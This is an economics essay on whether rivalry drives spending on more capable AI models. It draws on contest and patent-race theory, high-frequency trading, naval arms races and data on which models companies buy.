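The prize may also grow. If cheaper AI can do work that nobody previously thought worth paying for, the market expands and spending rises in all three contests. But the new work causes that rise, and rivalry only determines how much of the gain the competitors use up.

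If only A's costs halve in Tullock's contest, A wins two times out of three, and total spending falls from 50 to about 44. Spending therefore stays higher when cost savings spread quickly to everyone than when one company can keep them to itself.

Faster releases don't necessarily raise spending either. Suppose a year-long lead is worth 100. Two rivals in Tullock's contest then spend a total of 50 a year. If new models arrive every six months instead, each lead lasts half as long and is worth 50. The rivals together spend 25 on each round, which is still 50 a year. Spending did rise with every release in the first example of the two agencies, because each new model had a fixed price and won as many clients as the last.

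### What to look for

Even exponential growth in two countries' military spending doesn't prove that they are racing each other. Smith points out that the growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or from both countries responding to a third. The models lead to more specific predictions, which we can check against earlier races and current spending on AI.

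1. **Spending follows the prize.** In Tullock's contest and the all-pay auction, doubling the prize doubles spending. Spending should therefore rise when a lead becomes worth more, even if the work that AI can do hasn't changed. A larger market would also attract a company without competitors, so the best evidence would be a change in the value of being first.

2. **Spending reacts to rivals.** A competitor's purchase or new model should change what others spend, after allowing for prices and for their own needs. In Richardson's model and the margin model they spend more. In Tullock's contest they may spend less if the competitor is already far ahead. Finding no reaction would count against an arms race, although rivals could still be overinvesting.

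3. **Spending survives poor joint returns.** Competitors should keep spending even when they earn little or nothing as a group, because each would do worse by stopping alone. Buyers who wanted AI only for its absolute value would cut back if it didn't pay for itself. Hope of later profits could also keep people spending, so this prediction is hard to test over a short period.

4. **Spending stops when the prize shrinks, the money runs out or a rival gives up.** The last of these is the most informative. A company that buys AI to stay ahead of a competitor has less reason to upgrade once that competitor has left the market, whereas a company that buys it to get its work done has as much reason as before.

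## Do AI developers invest more when rivals are close or when one leads?

In Tullock's contest, a competitor whose rival spends enough does best to spend less or give up. It matters whether AI developers behave this way, because users can keep buying better models only if somebody keeps paying to build them. Economists have studied the question mainly through patent races, in which companies compete to be the first to patent an invention.

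### Why patent races can produce too much research

The earliest formal models came from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and from Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets them out in a common form. Each firm chooses its research effort, x, once, at the start. More effort gives it a higher chance of success in any short period, however long it has already been trying. Its expected profit is

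xV/(r + X) − c(x)

Here V is the value of the prize, X is the firms' total effort, r is the rate at which they discount the future, and c(x) is the cost of effort x.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the discount rate is 10% a year. A lab costs 10 to set up and then has about a 10% chance of success each year. With n labs, each expects to earn 100/(n + 1) before paying its setup cost.

| Labs | Average wait | Each lab's profit | Profit of all labs |
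|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 years | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 15 | 45 |
| 9 | 1.1 years | 0 | 0 |

The labs would do best as a group if there were two, but new ones keep entering until there are nine. A third lab expects to earn 25 before costs. Only 8.3 of this comes from the invention arriving sooner, and the other 16.7 is taken from the first two labs' expected earnings.

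This is too much research from the labs' point of view, but it may not be too much for everyone else. If the invention were worth 1,000 to society and its owner could collect only 100 of that, nine labs would be exactly the right number. Vickers reports that Dasgupta and Stiglitz compared the market with a planned economy and found that the market could have either too many firms or too few.

In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in Loury's model by having firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. With this change, an extra rival leads each firm to do more research, partly because a high rate of spending costs less in total when the race will end sooner. In Loury's model, an extra rival leads each firm to do less, although the total amount of research rises.

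AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs, since they build data centres in advance and pay researchers by the month. Vickers combined the two models and couldn't determine whether more rivals would raise or lower each firm's spending.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In these early models, every firm chooses its effort before the race begins, so nobody can be ahead. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) let competitors see each other's progress and adjust their effort. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. In the version that Vickers compares to a tug-of-war, the prize goes to whoever first gets a certain number of steps ahead.

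We can reproduce the pattern with Tullock's contest. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, won by the first to get two steps ahead. In each round one of them gains a step, and each developer's chance of gaining it equals its share of that round's spending.

| Position | Spending in the next round | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 18.0 | 50% |
| One step ahead | 12.3 | 91% |
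| One step behind | 2.8 | 9% |

The two developers spend a combined 36 when they are level, but only 15 when one is a step ahead. The follower spends less because winning the next round would only make it level again, a position worth about 19 since an expensive fight would still lie ahead. The leader can then spend less too, because its rival is spending so little.

Other models give similar results. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that the leader in a two-stage race does more research than the follower, and that both do more if the follower catches up. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), which used a model without technological uncertainty, found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. How far ahead a firm must be to discourage its rival depends partly on how much each values the prize and how efficient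 each is at research. A follower with a rich parent company might therefore stay in a race that an independent firm would leave.

The 1987 model gives a clear answer to this section's question, but *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of the model, supports it only weakly. Tied competitors invested more near the end of the race. However, leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

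### Why a leader might rest, or keep going

When a leader already sells a successful model, a new one would replace its existing earnings. Suppose the leader earns 60 a year and would earn 100 with a better model, so developing that model would gain it only 40. A newcomer that developed the model first would earn 50 in competition with the old leader, and all 50 would be a gain because it has no existing earnings to lose. Economists call this the replacement effect, after Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work, and it suggests that newcomers have more reason to innovate.

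Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that this comparison leaves out what happens to the leader if it does nothing. Suppose the leader would earn 100 if it got there first but 20 if the newcomer did. The leader would then pay up to 80 to be first, while the newcomer would pay only 50. The leader has more at stake whenever two competing firms would together earn less than one firm alone, and it might even buy the invention and never use it.

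Jennifer Reinganum objected that the result may reverse when nobody knows who will succeed or when. In the example, the leader keeps earning 60 until somebody makes the breakthrough, so its research hastens the end of those earnings. If the new model were good enough to leave the loser with nothing, both firms would compete for 100, but only the leader would give up 60. Vickers reviewed the dispute and concluded that no assumption about who moves first was entirely satisfactory in models where firms choose their research only once.

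Pre-emption is harder in AI than in this example because no patent covers a capability such as writing software. Building a better model first doesn't stop rivals from building one as good. AI also has several established developers, and Vickers shows that established firms may each leave it to the others to pay for keeping a newcomer out.

### What happened in British industry

The most influential evidence on real companies comes from *Competition and Innovation* (2005), in which Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited by later patents, and competition by how low an industry's profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition and then fell, forming an inverted U. It peaked near the level of competition in the typical industry, where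 margins were about 5%.

Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful inventor may drive its rivals out. Aghion and colleagues therefore studied changes in competition caused by policies such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and they still found an inverted U.

Their explanation is based on what a firm earns before it innovates as well as after. For example, a firm one step ahead might earn 100 and the firm behind it nothing. When the two are level, each earns 50 if they avoid competing on price, and nothing if they compete fully.

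| | No price competition | Full price competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from moving ahead of a level rival** | 50 | 100 |
| **Immediate gain from catching up** | 50 | 0 |

Fiercer competition gives firms that are level with their rivals more reason to get ahead, which Aghion and colleagues call the "escape-competition effect". It also gives firms that are behind less reason to catch up, although catching up would still give them a chance to move ahead later.

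The inverted U appears because competition also changes how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so industries stay level for long periods and more competition would spur innovation. When competition is intense, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to catch up. The data also supported the predictions that gaps between firms are wider in more competitive industries and that the inverted U is steeper where firms are close together.

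Aghion and colleagues assume that if a leader advances again, the follower automatically copies the leader's previous technology. The leader can't increase its lead, so it does no research, whereas the leader in Harris and Vickers' model works harder than its rival. Whether AI developers invest more when rivals are close or when one leads therefore depends heavily on how easily followers can copy.

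The study is also better evidence about inventions than about spending. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead of patents, they found the same shape, but they had far fewer observations and the result wasn't statistically significant.

### When a rival's progress lowers a model's value

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies some of these ideas to AI developers. In its model, customers choose a developer by comparing capability and price. If four developers are equal, each has 25% of the market. With the paper's parameters, a developer that improves its capability by 10% at the same price raises its share to about 30%, and each of the others falls to about 23%. If all four improve by 10%, the shares don't change.

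A trained model can therefore lose economic value while working exactly as well as before. Zhang and Zhang give its yearly rate of depreciation as

δ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × gap

The first term, δ₀, is ordinary wear and upkeep, set at 8%. In the second, g is the growth of the technological frontier, set at 10% a year, and δ₁ measures how much that growth hurts a developer that does not advance. The last term applies only to developers behind the leader and grows the further behind they are.

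Zhang and Zhang derive δ₁ from how strongly customers respond to capability, θ, and the number of developers, N:

δ₁ = 1 + θ(1 − 1/N)

With θ = 2.5 and four developers, δ₁ is about 2.9, so a leader that stops improving loses about 37% of its model's value in a year. The paper calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

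Competition causes only part of that loss. Taken literally, the formula gives δ₁ = 1 for a single developer, whose model would still lose 18% a year because Zhang and Zhang assume that the frontier advances regardless of how much developers spend.

They also ran simulations with four developers. When one raised its research spending by half and the others kept to their old policies, the others' yearly depreciation rose from 23% to over 40%, and the first developer had nearly the whole market within five years. In another run, a developer stopped all research and lost its market within three years. In a third, the developers started out very unequal and gradually converged.

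The simulations show how large the effects become over time and when a small lead grows or fades, but they can't confirm that AI markets work this way, because they run on the equations they are supposed to test. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Zhang and Zhang match their 23% to the formula by setting δ₁ to 1.5 instead of the 2.9 that their parameters imply. A developer that lost 23% of its market share each year would still have about half of it after three years.

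Zhang and Zhang's central result, that a rival's advance lowers the value of a developer's model, is close to an assumption. They assume that when a rival improves, one more unit of a developer's own capability becomes less valuable to it. Escalation requires the opposite, that a rival's gain makes the next unit worth more. Their theorem gives the investment a developer needs to preserve its model's value, but doesn't establish that the investment would be worthwhile. Under their assumption, a developer whose rival moves ahead is closer to Harris and Vickers' discouraged follower than to a competitor in an arms race.

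The paper is a preprint from January 2026 with some references missing, so its percentages are best read as illustrations. Its account of depreciation is still useful, because a developer deciding whether to build a model needs to know how long the model will earn money.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead then changed 17 times by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. Half of the models that took the lead held it for about seven weeks or less. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, for a little over three months.

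Many of these changes in the leading model didn't change the leading company. By Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed from GPT-5 in August 2025 through GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. In four of those six changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The only other company to lead was Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro was ahead for about three weeks.

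Some of the leads are also too small to measure reliably. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In a later version of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again by 0.3 points, and the plausible range for each model is roughly 158 to 170.

Harris and Vickers' model predicts that developers this close together will all spend heavily. It also predicts that whoever gets ahead will probably stay ahead, which has been truer of companies than of individual models. OpenAI regularly replaces its own best model, which looks more like Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emption than the behavior of Arrow's monopolist, which has a weaker incentive to innovate. But a developer with no rivals might also release a better model every few months if customers would pay more for it.

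Vickers found that, over a series of races, intense competition in selling the product can lead to one firm's dominance, while milder competition can lead firms to overtake each other in turn. If AI developers do keep overtaking each other, one explanation in his model would be that they aren't competing very hard on price. Another would be that they can easily copy each other.

The index measures results, so it can't show whether a close race made developers spend more. Developers may also have stronger models than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, point out that a longer delay before release lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

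### When following beats leading

Short leads make it attractive to be a fast follower, a competitor that stays behind the leader and copies its advances at lower cost. A follower can learn from published research, hire the leader's staff or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation.

A follower also learns which ideas failed. Suppose a leader tries approaches that cost 35 each and work half the time. It will spend 70 on average to find one that works, while a follower that knows which approach works needs at most 35. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* starts from a related point, that the option to wait has value when an investment is uncertain and irreversible.

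Whether waiting pays depends mostly on how long the follower takes to catch up. Suppose each generation of models lasts a year. The leader pays 70 to develop its model and earns 10 a month until the follower catches up. The follower pays 20, and once it has caught up, each earns 4 a month.

| Follower's lag | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −4 | 16 |
| 4 months | 2 | 12 |
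| 5 months | 8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 20 | 0 |

On average, actual lags fall within this range, though some have been much longer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed by about four months since January 2026. The payoffs in the table are invented, though, so we can't tell from these lags alone which strategy earns more. A follower may also be behind because it has fewer chips rather than because it chose to wait.

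Leading is worth more if customers stay after the follower catches up, or if they help the leader improve. Zhang and Zhang model the second possibility as a "data flywheel", in which a better model attracts more users, whose activity provides data for training the next one. A small lead grows into a monopoly if developers learn from this data quickly and it stays useful for long enough, but otherwise the lead fades.

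There is little evidence so far that the top model's lead is growing. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong cites an estimate that its lead over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, and argues that if the estimate is right, the market is no longer winner-take-all.

Developers that quickly catch up with the leader help renew users' demand for better models, because a company won't keep its advantage for long if its rivals can soon get an equally good model cheaply. But they also reduce what a developer can earn by building the next model. In the example, the leader would lose money if followers caught up in less than about 3.7 months. Every developer would then prefer to wait for another to go first, and nobody would build the better model that users wanted unless investors or a government covered the loss.

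## What happened to spending in earlier races for speed and arms?

Like AI developers, financial traders soon lose any advantage as competitors catch up. They still kept paying for more speed because every price movement gave the fastest trader a new chance to profit.

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Some of their profit comes from latency arbitrage, which means reacting first to news that everyone can see. If futures on the S&P 500 share index rise in Chicago, a fund that trades in New York and tracks the same index should rise too. For a moment, though, somebody in New York is still offering the fund at the old price, and the trader whose order arrives first can buy it cheaply.

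*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied this trade using exchange data recorded to the millisecond. A typical opportunity lasted about 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 by 2011, yet the profit from each one barely changed. The paper estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

### Why the prize survived

Competition usually reduces profits because rivals offer customers a better price. Suppose a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00, and news then raises their value to £10.02. The first trader to buy them gains £20, whether that takes 97 milliseconds or 7. A rival can't win the shares by bidding £10.01, because the exchange fills orders at the posted price on a first-come, first-served basis, so traders compete on speed alone.

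The market maker also races to cancel its old offer before anyone accepts it. Exchanges process requests one at a time, so someone comes first even if everyone sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment.

The prize therefore survives however cheap speed becomes, as in the contest models.

### Counting the losers

Ordinary market records include completed trades but not failed attempts, so they can't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, instead used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in total. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

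| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races in each of the 100 largest stocks | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in those stocks | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total prize in the UK | About £60 million a year |
| Total prize in stock markets worldwide | About $5 billion a year |

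The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two attempts must be to count as a race. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

Investors ultimately pay for the races. A market maker that expects to lose money on outdated offers charges more for every trade to protect itself. Aquilina and colleagues put the profits from races at 0.42 hundredths of a percent of trading volume, or £4.20 on trades worth £100,000. A household saving for retirement would hardly notice this, but a large pension fund might.

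The $5 billion is the value of the prize, and neither study measured how much firms spent to win it. In Tullock's contest, six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of that, or a little over $4 billion a year. In an all-pay auction, they would together spend $5 billion on average. The real firms aren't equal, and some evidently make good profits, so actual spending could be well below either figure.

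Trading firms have kept adding new equipment to trade faster. They have bought microwave links and undersea cables, moved their trading programs from software into specialized hardware, and rented space on the roofs of exchanges. In 2021, traders learned of a plan for dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. In about a decade, the usual unit for measuring trading speed went from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths.

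Some slower firms stayed in the market. Participants outside the top six made 58% of the offers that racing traders accepted. In one version of the theory, a slow market maker loses every race but still breaks even, because the prices that cover fast firms' risks also cover its own. A company that falls behind in a race may survive as long as its customers bear the cost.

### Replacing the race with an auction

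Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges stop processing orders continuously and hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange would settle all the orders that arrived during each interval together, at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer before the next auction. If it didn't, traders would bid against one another for its shares until the price reached about £10.02. The £20 would then go to the market maker instead of the fastest trader.

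Being slightly faster would also matter much less often. A trader with a lead of 10 millionths of a second could use it only if news arrived so close to an auction that the trader could respond in time and its rival couldn't. With auctions every tenth of a second, this would apply to about one piece of news in 10,000.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. They also note that firms that profit from the present system have a strong incentive to preserve it. If the estimate is right, the race continues because of a rule that exchanges could change. Without the profits from latency arbitrage, traders would have little reason to pay to be another millionth of a second faster.

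### The dreadnought race

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. *Dreadnought* made older battleships much less valuable, and Britain had more older battleships than any other country.

Arrow's replacement effect suggests that Britain should have been the last country to build a battleship armed mainly with big guns, because its existing fleet had the most value to lose. But the United States and Japan were already planning such ships, so the old fleet would have lost its value anyway, and Britain could only choose whether to be first. Its decision is closer to the pre-emption that Gilbert and Newbery described.

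The new design also gave Germany a chance to catch up. It had been far behind in the old type of battleship, but both countries had to start again with the new one. In 1908, Germany adopted a programme of four large warships a year. The British government planned to order four of its own in 1909, but ordered eight because of fears that Germany was secretly building faster. Germany turned out to be building more slowly than the British had feared.

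When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had about 20 of the new battleships and Germany about 13. Germany's naval spending had roughly doubled since 1905, and Britain's had risen by more than half since 1907. Some of this growth came from larger and more expensive ships.

Britain was unusually explicit about how it would respond to its rivals. Smith cites its prewar policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. In 1912, Britain changed its target to a 60% lead over Germany in the new battleships. Under that rule, if Germany built five more ships, Britain would build eight, leaving Germany three further behind.

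This rule resembles the margin model, except that Germany couldn't afford to keep trying. From 1912 it prioritized its army, which faced France and a recovering Russia, while disputes over taxes limited what it could spend on the army and navy. Germany continued to build battleships, but in 1913 its naval leaders indicated that they could accept a ratio close to the one Britain wanted.

Military competition as a whole didn't slow down. Richardson tested his equations on the total military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, and according to Smith, he took the exponential growth in that spending as support for the equations. The slowdown in battleships didn't mean that the rivalry was ending, because a country can give up one race while speeding up another.

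### Numbers and quality

The political scientist Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) distinguished between races in numbers, where each side builds more of the same weapons, and races in quality, where each side tries to invent better ones. He thought races in quality were safer. In a race in numbers, a country's lead can keep growing and the burden gets heavier every year. In a race in quality, each major invention reduces the value of earlier weapons, so the country that was behind gets another chance to catch up.

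The dreadnought, a new type of battleship, briefly brought Germany closer to Britain in naval strength, but the two countries then competed over how many each could build, and Britain could build more. In AI, a developer's existing chips still help it build the next model, so a new generation of models is unlikely to put every competitor back on equal terms.

Huntington suggested that a race in quality might be a desirable form of competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, at least compared with limited wars. When the Federation of American Scientists later reprinted his essay, its newsletter predicted that many members would question this view. His argument is about the risk of war, and a race in quality won't necessarily keep spending low, because a new weapon can make both sides replace equipment that still works.

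### After the Washington Treaty

After the First World War, another naval race was under way, mainly between the United States, Britain and Japan. All three had expensive building plans, and Britain was heavily in debt. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships, in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with lower limits for France and Italy. The five countries also agreed to scrap many ships and, with a few exceptions, to start no new battleships for ten years.

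The treaty solved the same kind of problem that the two advertising agencies faced. Both agencies would gain if they both held back, but neither could trust the other to do it. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so each country could see whether the others were keeping the agreement.

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many cruisers a country could have. The signatories soon began building cruisers as large as the rules allowed. In 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit the number of cruisers too. But Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936.

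The treaty therefore ended a very expensive form of competition for more than a decade and encouraged a cheaper one. A batch auction would also redirect competition, from speed to price, which would benefit investors. The effect of a limit on spending depends on what rivals can still compete over and whether that competition benefits anyone else.

### How often do countries react to their rivals?

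Economists have looked for arms races by testing whether one country's military spending rises after its rival's does. They have found this pattern less often than the popularity of the idea would suggest. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) says that even the evidence for a Cold War race between the superpowers is ambiguous and depends heavily on how researchers set up the test.

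India and Pakistan are the main exception. Several studies found that each country's military budget responded to the other's in a fairly stable way from 1962 to 1997. Smith notes that this pattern seemed to break down afterwards, around the time both countries became nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons may have changed how much security each country could buy with more tanks and aircraft, but the break in the data isn't enough to establish this.

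Hostility between India and Pakistan may explain even the earlier pattern. Dunne and colleagues mention a 1994 study by Oren in which the apparent arms race disappeared after he accounted for the level of hostility between the two countries. A border crisis, for example, could lead both countries to spend more without either reacting to the other's budget.

Researchers using different models have repeatedly failed to find clear evidence of an arms race between Greece and Turkey, even though the two countries have been rivals for generations.

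Dunne and colleagues also studied a much larger group of 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. After allowing for income, population, war and other influences, they found that rivals' military spending had a small and statistically insignificant effect on a country's own. But in an analysis that left out most members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, countries spent more when the countries relevant to their security spent more. These were mostly neighbours, whether hostile or not. One of the researchers' explanations is that countries try to keep up with their neighbours' latest equipment even when those neighbours don't threaten them.

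Imitation like this could keep demand growing without an arms race. A company might likewise buy an AI model because others in its industry have one, even if it hasn't lost any customers to them.

The more strongly rivals react to each other's spending, the more of a rise in spending their rivalry could explain. Suppose each of two countries spends an extra 20 pence for every extra pound its rival spends. If a border crisis makes each want to spend another £1, each will eventually spend £1.25 more. Their reactions to each other account for 25 pence, or a fifth, of that increase. If each reacted with 80 pence instead, each would spend £5 more, and four-fifths of the increase would come from their reactions.

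### Why the tests may miss a race

A study that finds no reaction may have missed one. Smith points out that a test of Richardson's model also tests every other choice the researcher made, including how to measure arms and how long a country takes to respond. Last year's budget also predicts this year's very well, which leaves little for a rival's spending to explain. And because the model is flexible, a researcher can keep changing the test until it confirms what they already believed.

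Annual budgets can also hide a country's reaction to a rival. Britain clearly responded to Germany's battleships in 1909, but total military spending also includes soldiers' pay, food and pensions. A country might even respond by shifting money from its army to its navy, leaving its total budget unchanged.

There is also little reason to expect countries to react the same way every year. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that theory predicts changes in how strongly countries respond and that most of the evidence supports this. They also warn against studying two countries in isolation. Germany's move from ships to soldiers is easy to understand only when Russia and France are considered alongside Britain.

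Dunne and Smith add that researchers have mostly studied countries that build similar weapons in large numbers, because those races are the easiest to measure. Races over quality, or between opponents with different kinds of weapons, may matter more. Competition over AI capability is mainly about quality, so the weak results from military budgets are only slight evidence against the idea that competition drives demand for more capable AI.

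### What carries over to AI

The trading studies most clearly support the idea that a race can continue after further improvement has almost no other use. A faster cable does little for anyone outside the race. For example, an investor saving for 20 years gains nothing noticeable if a fund's price adjusts after 7 milliseconds instead of 97. So we can be fairly confident that traders who paid for those milliseconds wanted to be ahead of other traders.

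We can't make the same inference when a company buys a better AI model, because the model may also save staff time or do work that the old one couldn't. Similar spending would therefore be less wasteful in AI than in high-frequency trading.

The rewards for being slightly ahead also differ. A trader who arrives 5 millionths of a second early takes the whole prize, and the exchange's clock shows fairly clearly who was first. Most AI users aren't ranked so precisely, and in Tullock's contest rivals spend less when a small advantage has less effect on who wins.

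But the early move to electronic trading also benefited investors. Aquilina and colleagues report that the switch from human traders to computers clearly reduced the cost of trading, and most of the reductions seem to have come in the 1990s and early to mid-2000s. Firms kept buying speed after that, but the later improvements mainly helped one trading firm beat another.

AI could follow the same course in some markets. One sign would be companies continuing to pay for better models after their own costs and the quality of their work have stopped improving.

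## Do companies need the strongest model, or is a cheaper one good enough?

Companies do most of their AI work with models that are some way behind the best, but they move to better ones as prices fall. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, two services that let companies build AI models into their own software. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can choose from hundreds of models and switch between them easily. Both services charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word.

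### Better models for the same money

Demirer and colleagues scored each model with an index that combines eight tests of capability. In January 2025, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 30 points. By the end of the year, the median score was 44. The average price hardly changed that year. Customers paid about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between $2 and $4 per million tokens it generated.

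Meanwhile, any fixed level of capability was becoming much cheaper. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. A company that wanted nothing better than GPT-4 could have cut the cost of the same work by 99.9%. Customers as a group spent the savings on better models instead, so they evidently weren't satisfied with the models they had in 2023.

Switching to a newer model doesn't show that customers would have paid extra for it, because developers often release a new version at the same price as the old one, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. When Claude 4 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet immediately fell by about as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other developers' models fell little. A customer that can get a better model for the same price has reason to upgrade even without pressure from its own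 competitors.

Some customers didn't upgrade from Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its successor arrived, and demand for the older model remained substantial. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found that several versions of the same open-weight models were in use at the same time. The paper suggests that a company's existing software probably affects which version it chooses.

Few customers used the best models. In December 2025, 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 60 points or less, although the best scored more than 70. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that each extra point went with a price about 4% higher, so a model that scored ten points more cost almost 50% more. They conclude that for many uses, the best models weren't worth the higher price.

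Both services have unusual customers. OpenRouter's are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of their usage. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that their OpenRouter data covers just under 1% of the market for running models. The Azure records include more established companies but a narrower range of models, and they end in June 2025.

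### Why customers don't choose the cheapest

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score. Even so, open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from May to September 2025 in which closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, at an average price of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, closed models would have accounted for about 97% of spending.

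The same paper attributes part of the premium to the cost of switching. A company may have built its software, instructions and tests around one model. Changing them takes staff time and may break something. Switching costs can explain why a company stays with an expensive model, but they give it no reason to want a better one.

Customers may also pay more because mistakes are expensive. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter, describes customers as looking at the cost of a successful result instead of the cost of a token. Suppose a company can choose between two models for a task that it repeats many times:

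| | Cheaper model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| **Price per task** | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| **Chance of a mistake** | 15% | 5% |
| **Average cost per task if a mistake costs $5** | $0.85 | $1.25 |
| **Average cost per task if a mistake costs $50** | $7.60 | $3.50 |

The strongest model costs ten times as much as the cheaper one, but it saves a company money whenever a mistake costs more than $9. This holds even if the company has no competitors, so a preference for expensive models is not by itself evidence of competition.

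In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, a security executive complains that people use models such as Fable and Astra to write emails, often because the provider has made its best model the default. Some demand for frontier models therefore comes from people who use them out of habit and never compared them with anything else.

We know less about how many customers would accept a weaker model to save money. Demirer and colleagues estimated the response to price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. For each 1% that a host cut its price, it processed about 1.1% more tokens. But some of those tokens came from other hosts of the same model, and some of the increase may be due to OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically. *State of AI* reports that total demand responds little to price, but that hobbyists readily switch to cheap models and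 businesses with critical tasks keep paying high prices.

### The case that existing models are good enough

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that intelligence isn't what holds most organizations back. Their example is a tax authority that wants to use AI to detect fraud. Models can already review files and spot anomalies. The authority's main difficulty is justifying every adverse decision in law and defending it on appeal, and a better model would help only a little with that.

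Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most organizations would gain much less from replacing a six-month-old model with the latest one than from redesigning how people work. They make an exception for coding. Their precedent is American hospitals. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion digitizing medical records, yet more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day completing those records and a quarter of it with patients. The technology worked, but hospitals hadn't reorganized the work around it.

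If they are right, competition can't sustain demand for better models in most businesses. A better model wins a company customers only if it improves something they notice, such as quality, speed or price. If it improves nothing, the company gains neither in absolute terms nor relative to its rivals.

A company can also save a lot by waiting for cheaper models to catch up. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that costs $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, which suggests that a company willing to wait that long could pay less than a twentieth as much for similar capability. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) gives a less extreme comparison, in which mid-priced models offer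 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost.

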